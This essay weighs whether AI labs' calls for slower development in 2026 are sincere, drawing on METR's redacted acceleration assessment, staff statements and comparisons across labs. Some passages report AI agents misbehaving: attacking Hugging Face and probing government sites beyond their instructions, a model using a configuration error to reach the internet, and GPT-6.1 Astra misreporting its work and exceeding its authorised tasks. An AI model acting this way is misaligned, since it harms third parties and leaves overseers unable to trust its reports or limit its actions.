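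Signing carried little risk, at least at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed too. A copy of the first day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes 267 anonymous signatures, almost a quarter of the total. People who signed anonymously got no public credit, and may have feared that signing openly would cause trouble at work. But the letter doesn't show what the typical employee thinks, because even if all 1,324 signatories had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only a quarter of its staff.

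The rivals' signatures are evidence against the idea that the warnings are a trick to sell Claude, since OpenAI's chief scientist has no reason to help sell a competitor's product. The warnings could still be hype that benefits the whole industry.

### A resignation and a reply

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September, four days before Amodei's first essay on pacing. In a post on X, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt", he added. He said he had heard executives and senior researchers express fear privately and then choose milder words for the press. But he also accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning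 that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

Coxon is a good witness because he condemned the industry but still said its fear was sincere. If he had only wanted to embarrass Anthropic, he could have called its warnings hype, as many critics already had. He also left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up that equity is evidence of what Coxon himself believes, but for what the executives believe, we have only his account of private conversations.

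Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and did not resign, replied that Coxon was right. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* quotes more of the reply, in which Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

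A marketing department would be very unlikely to choose that sentence for a company about to sell shares. The sentence also strengthens Mowshowitz's complaint that Amodei hasn't explained why he is confident that AI can be built safely, although Hubinger didn't claim that building it safely was impossible.

City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson who responded to the row by supporting a lawful, verifiable way for the industry "to pace how we release powerful models". Coxon had complained about what the labs were building, which slower releases wouldn't necessarily change.

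Anthropic's current and former employees are probably more frightened of AI than AI researchers in general, because the company attracts people who worry about AI, and a researcher who thinks everything is going well seldom resigns in public. On whether Anthropic is handling the danger well, current employees are biased in its favor, since they usually hold shares and have chosen to keep working there, while those who left are biased against it. An outsider could get a better picture by surveying all the staff anonymously and asking each for a probability of catastrophe.

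Such a survey still wouldn't establish the company's motives, because having researchers who really were afraid would also make it easier for a company to profit from fear.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

Employees can describe what they believe, but measuring whether a lab has slowed down requires access to its data. Amodei's September promise to admit embedded evaluators was meant to provide that access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced the first team, from METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

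CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR researchers have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. As the September plan promised, Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require "narrowly defined" redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

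Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report on these terms.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.
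- In the third, which so far means METR, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. It wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement, since it relies on donations and takes no payment for this work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The labs do give it free use of their models. Operational independence is harder, because an evaluator that specializes in examining frontier labs from the inside depends on those labs for continued access.

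Fear of losing access doesn't seem to have softened METR's published criticism of Anthropic. In May, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that called the risk from automated research very low, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 16 November, OpenAI signed up four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz also says former OpenAI safety researchers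 found the conditions unacceptable.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR's best-known finding about Anthropic came from an investigation that started a month before Amodei made his promise, not from the embedded team. METR published the finding on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and use of AI.

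They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade. Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
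|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only the noise in the data under a single method. With a different method, the speed-up can almost disappear. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report METR's caution that the gain might not extend to "messy" tasks that are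 harder to define.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. Those using the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without AI. But 12-fold productivity and a doubled pace could both be accurate. If people's own work takes up 55% of the time needed for an advance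 and waiting for experiments takes the rest, making people 12 times as fast only doubles the overall pace.

Outsiders could hardly have known that progress had sped up, because Anthropic had trained three models since the summer that it hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. He thinks the insiders were right all along and wonders why so many people needed METR to convince them.

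### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed what it couldn't discuss where possible, but some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they conceal. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. For example, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and readers can't check its conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

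Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, responded on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and could give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster. As with the security work, the company has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to make the same choice.

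McCandlish also stressed that this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, so it doesn't test Anthropic's promise to them of "narrowly defined" redactions. If the embedded team's first reports have gaps this large, though, the promise will have done little to limit redactions.

In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, warned against talking of "verifying" and "auditing" before there is anything precise to verify (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra, 2026). She argued that labs don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could show to be false, and that a model that does well on alignment tests may have learned to game them. Full access to Anthropic's files wouldn't solve either problem. Evaluators also depend on the company to tell them which files matter, even when nobody there is trying to mislead them.

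On one point, outsiders can compare what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version of the August risk report described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

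This is the opposite of what the hype theory predicts, since a company trying to make its technology sound powerful would have published the larger number. But a factor of two was the threshold in Anthropic's own policy, so the company had a different reason to prefer a figure below two.

### Speeding up while asking to slow down

METR's finding became public two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. The speed-up was Amodei's first reason for calling for a slower pace, though many headlines contrasted the finding with his call. METR's estimate supports him on both the faster pace and AI's part in it, but dates the change to late 2025 rather than the summer. The speed-up strengthens his case for slowing down and doesn't make his call insincere.

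Anthropic, however, is still speeding up. The last of the three unreleased models finished training in September or October, around the time Amodei was asking everyone to slow down. He hadn't promised to slow down alone, so this broke no commitment, but it did go against his warning.

METR's data can't show whether the essay changed anything, because the investigation ended 47 days after the essay came out and the estimate averages over about a year. The investigation also ended before the training delay could have had any effect. That effect may be small compared with the acceleration. Even if the six-week delay had stopped all progress, which it didn't, a lab moving at twice its old pace for the other 46 weeks of a year would still make 92 weeks of progress at the old rate.

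A second assessment in 2027, using the same method, would be a much better test. It would have to cover a long period, because a modest slowdown wouldn't show up in a few months of scores. Even with a year of data, METR couldn't tell whether the pace had risen by half or nearly tripled.

Anthropic also had little to lose by allowing the finding's release. The finding worries people who fear recursive self-improvement, but it could appeal to investors, who had just read a prospectus whose growth plan depended on that self-improvement. A report that Anthropic's safeguards had failed would have had no such appeal, so letting evaluators publish one would be better evidence of good faith.

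### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before the listing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released the MisAnthropic Statement. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the signatories' argument that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI that could concentrate power and escape human control, yet races to build it first. The signatories want the public to reject the company's attempt to gather power in the name of the greater good.

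Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* sets out the grounds:

- Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next.
- In February it dropped its commitment to pause alone if its safeguards weren't ready.
- It allegedly tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while supporting stronger oversight in public.

The first two are documented. The third fits Anthropic's push to amend California's SB 1047, but is harder to reconcile with its support for SB 53 and with Amodei's claim that the company helped pass New York's RAISE Act. A company can weaken a bill and then help pass it, so both accounts of what happened in New York might be right.

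Mint's report includes no reply from Anthropic. The company's standing answer would be that if it doesn't build self-improving AI, others will, and with less care. The signatories see that answer as the problem, because a lab that uses its reputation for safety to win trust, then cites its rivals' behaviour to justify dropping a safety commitment, is asking people to trust it on something it no longer promises.

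The Center for AI Safety led the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also lists the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development. The signatories share a distrust of Anthropic, but agreement about the danger can't be why they signed, since some want to slow AI down and others want to speed it up.

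Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival lab. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which Anthropic had named in October as a possible evaluator, so his signature suggests that at least one candidate wouldn't simply defer to Anthropic. But the statement's grounds were already public when people signed it. A thousand signatures show how many people find the case persuasive, but Coxon, Hubinger and METR could report things known only inside the company.

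## How other AI companies compare

Anthropic's rivals have also asked for limits on AI while releasing new models. If labs with different leaders and public positions all keep releasing models, competition explains the releases better than anything specific to Anthropic. A more useful comparison would then cover what each company asked for, what it gave up and how much outsiders could check.

### OpenAI before 2026

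OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared people would use the full model for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, led the research team that built GPT-2.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was pre-emptive. The company didn't sell access to its language models until 2020, so the delay lost it no customers, and it brought a small lab worldwide press coverage. The delay also didn't keep the technology scarce for long, because by August two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and published their own copy of the full model.

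OpenAI already had a commercial interest in ChatGPT when it called for limits on AI in 2023. In February of that year, it wrote that it would operate as if the risks of AI were existential. In May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Six days later, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that labs could agree to cap how much frontier capability grows each year. It also called for an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect and restrict the most powerful AI projects. Amodei asked for something similar more than three years later.

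OpenAI's private requests were milder. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Billy Perrigo, TIME, 2023) describes documents TIME obtained from the European Commission. In a September 2022 paper sent to officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system under the draft AI Act, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The high-risk label would have brought heavy legal duties. The version of the act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its comments.

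The two positions are compatible. *Governance of superintelligence* exempts models below a high threshold and describes the risks of the systems then on sale as comparable to those of other internet technologies. OpenAI wanted strict rules for future models and light ones for its current products. A company worried about superintelligence could sincerely hold that view, but it was also the least burdensome one for OpenAI, since the strict rules would not have applied to anything it was selling. As with Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the public learned what OpenAI was telling lawmakers only because someone else published it.

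### Pauses, and a model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help.

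The slowdown was therefore partly a reaction and partly a precaution. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the attack, and said this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns. OpenAI still planned to release the model eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the safeguards were good enough and that only testers would have access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first. The company had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run four days earlier.

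The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) ties the second pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. The timing of the announcement makes the pause look like a response to a different incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had overstepped their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the 11-day pause must have begun around 20 September, five days before the public heard about it. OpenAI didn't disclose the restart until 23 October.

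OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research systems had caused great expense and delay, and that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. But a company whose software has broken into someone else's servers risks lawsuits and investigations if it carries on unchanged, so a lab that cared only about money might have stopped too. The September pause and much of the August one are therefore weak evidence of motive.

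OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. The company had planned to release the model in October but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. OpenAI acted before any customer had used the model. Still, few businesses would pay for an agent that misreports its own work, so OpenAI might have made the same decision for commercial reasons alone.

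OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving its predecessor. Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) also notes how close together the two decisions came. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the company's measure of how far a model can speed up the development of other models. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters.

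Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had overtaken OpenAI's earlier Astra on some coding tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had beaten it on an independent overall index at a lower price. OpenAI responded with a new version eight days after Fable 5.2 went on sale and cut the price by 20%. The new version still ranked only second on the index, with 62 points to Fable's 65 and Carbon's 60. When rivals are this close, a lab that holds a model back for two months can expect to lose customers, whatever its leaders believe about the danger.

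### A limit on how smart AI can get

In September, Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and said it had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, The Indian Express reported. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted labs to share capability thresholds, accept outside audits and pause voluntarily when they couldn't show that the risks were under control, according to Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA*. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, five days after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, he proposed a way to measure such thresholds.

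His measure is log-perplexity. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and a score of 0.76 to 47%.

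Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the model that began producing important new mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Labs would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific goal. One goal might be finding a replacement for today's practice of reading models' written reasoning. Labs would then agree on the next limit.

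Pachocki's plan limits how capable a model can become, whereas Amodei's waiting period limits how soon a new model can help build the next one. Labs could race at full speed until they reached Pachocki's limit but would then have to stop, so his plan is closer to the pause in Anthropic's June post. It also partly answers what a lab would have to achieve before continuing, which Amodei left open. But Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be.

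He acknowledges several problems with the measure. Labs train and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. The second problem is serious. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

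Publishing the scores helped OpenAI's competitors, who can now see how its pretraining is going. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked the company and said it had shared more than Anthropic had. But outsiders can't repeat the test, because OpenAI measured perplexity on internal code that they don't have. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that comparable figures from other labs aren't available. This makes it hard to judge whether, by proposing a limit, OpenAI is offering to stop first because it leads in pretraining or asking its rivals to wait because it is behind.

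Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they asked for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before labs pass each capability threshold. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman admitted on X that this was "not a natural position" for him to be excited about. Tech Trenches objects that the post contains no number, timeline or enforcement body, and sees the two companies as making the same appeal together. OpenAI's promise has the same weakness as Amodei's promise to stop, because the company would decide for itself whether people were losing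 control.

The post describes the September pause as a decision to do safety and security work "at a real competitive cost", without mentioning the model that had got onto the internet. OpenAI presented its response to a failure as an example of restraint, much as Anthropic recast its training delay after the listing.

### Musk's letter and Musk's lab

Elon Musk asked for a pause while he was founding a new lab. He signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, dated 22 March 2023, which proposed a six-month pause only on models more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March. He announced the company in July and launched its chatbot, Grok, in November.

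This didn't break the letter's terms. xAI said its first Grok model was weaker than GPT-4, and the letter didn't cover such models. But that also means the pause would have held Musk back very little. A new lab needs months to hire people and buy chips before it can train a frontier model, and OpenAI would have had to pause in the meantime.

Musk's defenders can point out that he had been warning about AI since 2014. In July 2023 he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. Amodei gives essentially the same reason for continuing to develop frontier AI. In August 2024 Musk also backed California's SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI and which OpenAI opposed. That support is better evidence of his sincerity than his signature on the letter, because the bill was close to becoming law.

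Musk's case shows how hard it is for any lab to call for a pause without seeming self-interested. A pause would give a trailing lab time to catch up, as it would have given Musk in 2023, and it could help a leading lab stay ahead, as Futurism suspected Anthropic of wanting in June 2026. Critics dismiss Anthropic's essays on these grounds, and Musk's rivals could have dismissed his letter just as easily.

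When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Musk replied, "Dario is right." According to Outlook India, Musk outlined no policy of his own, and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. 9to5Mac reports in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026) that the company had released the model a month before Amodei's call and compared it to OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models. Musk made no commitments on xAI's behalf, whereas Altman promised to admit outside evaluators when he endorsed Amodei's essay.

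### Google DeepMind and Meta

Demis Hassabis supported restraint before the September essay appeared. He gave a conditional yes to a pause in January, proposed a gate for the most powerful models in July, and endorsed pacing in September. Tech Trenches says Amodei's November plan improves on the July proposal in places, partly because a government agency or licensed outsider would do the testing.

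Google DeepMind's position was less clear than Hassabis's. Shortly after Amodei's essay, Outlook India reported that the company was not endorsing an industry slowdown, and that Google's leaders still emphasised accelerating and staying at the frontier. The lab was also investing in safety, including a plan for controlling AI agents and tests in which evaluators don't know which company made the model. Hassabis may want a slowdown that his employer won't announce, and his conditional yes in an interview doesn't commit Google's product teams to one.

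Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially restricted access to it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon was on the market by mid-November, and its low price added to the pressure on OpenAI.

Mark Zuckerberg is the exception among these leaders. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models for safety and security reasons. The delay is consistent with an approach in which each company checks its own models and waits when one isn't ready, so Meta's words and conduct are easier to reconcile than those of the other labs.

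His approach works only if every lab waits when it should. OpenAI complained in its 30 November post that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. A lab in that position has a reason to shorten its own delays. Outsiders also have trouble telling why a company delays a model. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Mandatory risk reports might not solve this problem either, since Mowshowitz thinks Meta or xAI could game them.

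### A cigarette maker that wanted regulation

A tobacco industry case includes the kind of evidence that is missing for AI labs. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, and its competitors fought the claim and won in the Supreme Court in March 2000. Around the same time, Philip Morris began saying it would support FDA regulation if Congress passed a suitable law. It lobbied for such a law for years, and Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009.

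Litigation had by then forced the tobacco companies to open millions of pages of internal files. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, concluded from these files that Philip Morris's support for regulation was part of an effort to repair its public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The company also hoped that regulation would make it look like a responsible seller of a risky product and improve its position in lawsuits. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would help protect Marlboro, which already led the market.

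The resulting law gave the FDA real power over the ingredients and marketing of cigarettes, and many health groups supported it. A company can ask for a useful law for selfish reasons, so its motive doesn't settle whether lawmakers should pass it.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because Philip Morris had spent decades denying a danger that scientists had established, whereas AI labs are publicising one that many scientists still dispute. The files also reveal only Philip Morris's reasons for wanting regulation, not Anthropic's or OpenAI's. But the company's public statements were consistent with a real change of mind, and researchers could tell the difference only by reading its internal documents. Nobody has published a comparable set of files from an AI lab.

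In the table, "who could check" refers to the restraint each company claimed, since anyone can see what it released.

| Company | What it asked for | What it released | What cost it bore | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An option to pause, then slower progress and binding rules | Eight new models from June to November 2026 | Held back Mythos and delayed a training run by at least six weeks | METR's embedded team, subject to redactions |
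| OpenAI | Licences and a cap on growth in 2023, shared capability limits in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Paused training for two weeks and then 11 days, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | METR and Redwood in part, and four assessors with limited access since November |
| xAI | A six-month pause in 2023, support for pacing in 2026 | Grok models since November 2023, including Grok 4.6 in August 2026 | Musk promised none | Musk promised no checks |
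| Google DeepMind | Hassabis favoured a joint pause and a gate for powerful models | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon in autumn 2026 | Restricted access to Argon at first | Blind evaluators can test models, but not the pace of development |
| Meta | No industry-wide slowdown | Muse models | Delayed one Muse model | Mainly Meta itself |
| Philip Morris | FDA regulation of tobacco | Cigarettes throughout | Accepted legal limits from 2009 | Courts and researchers, through internal files |
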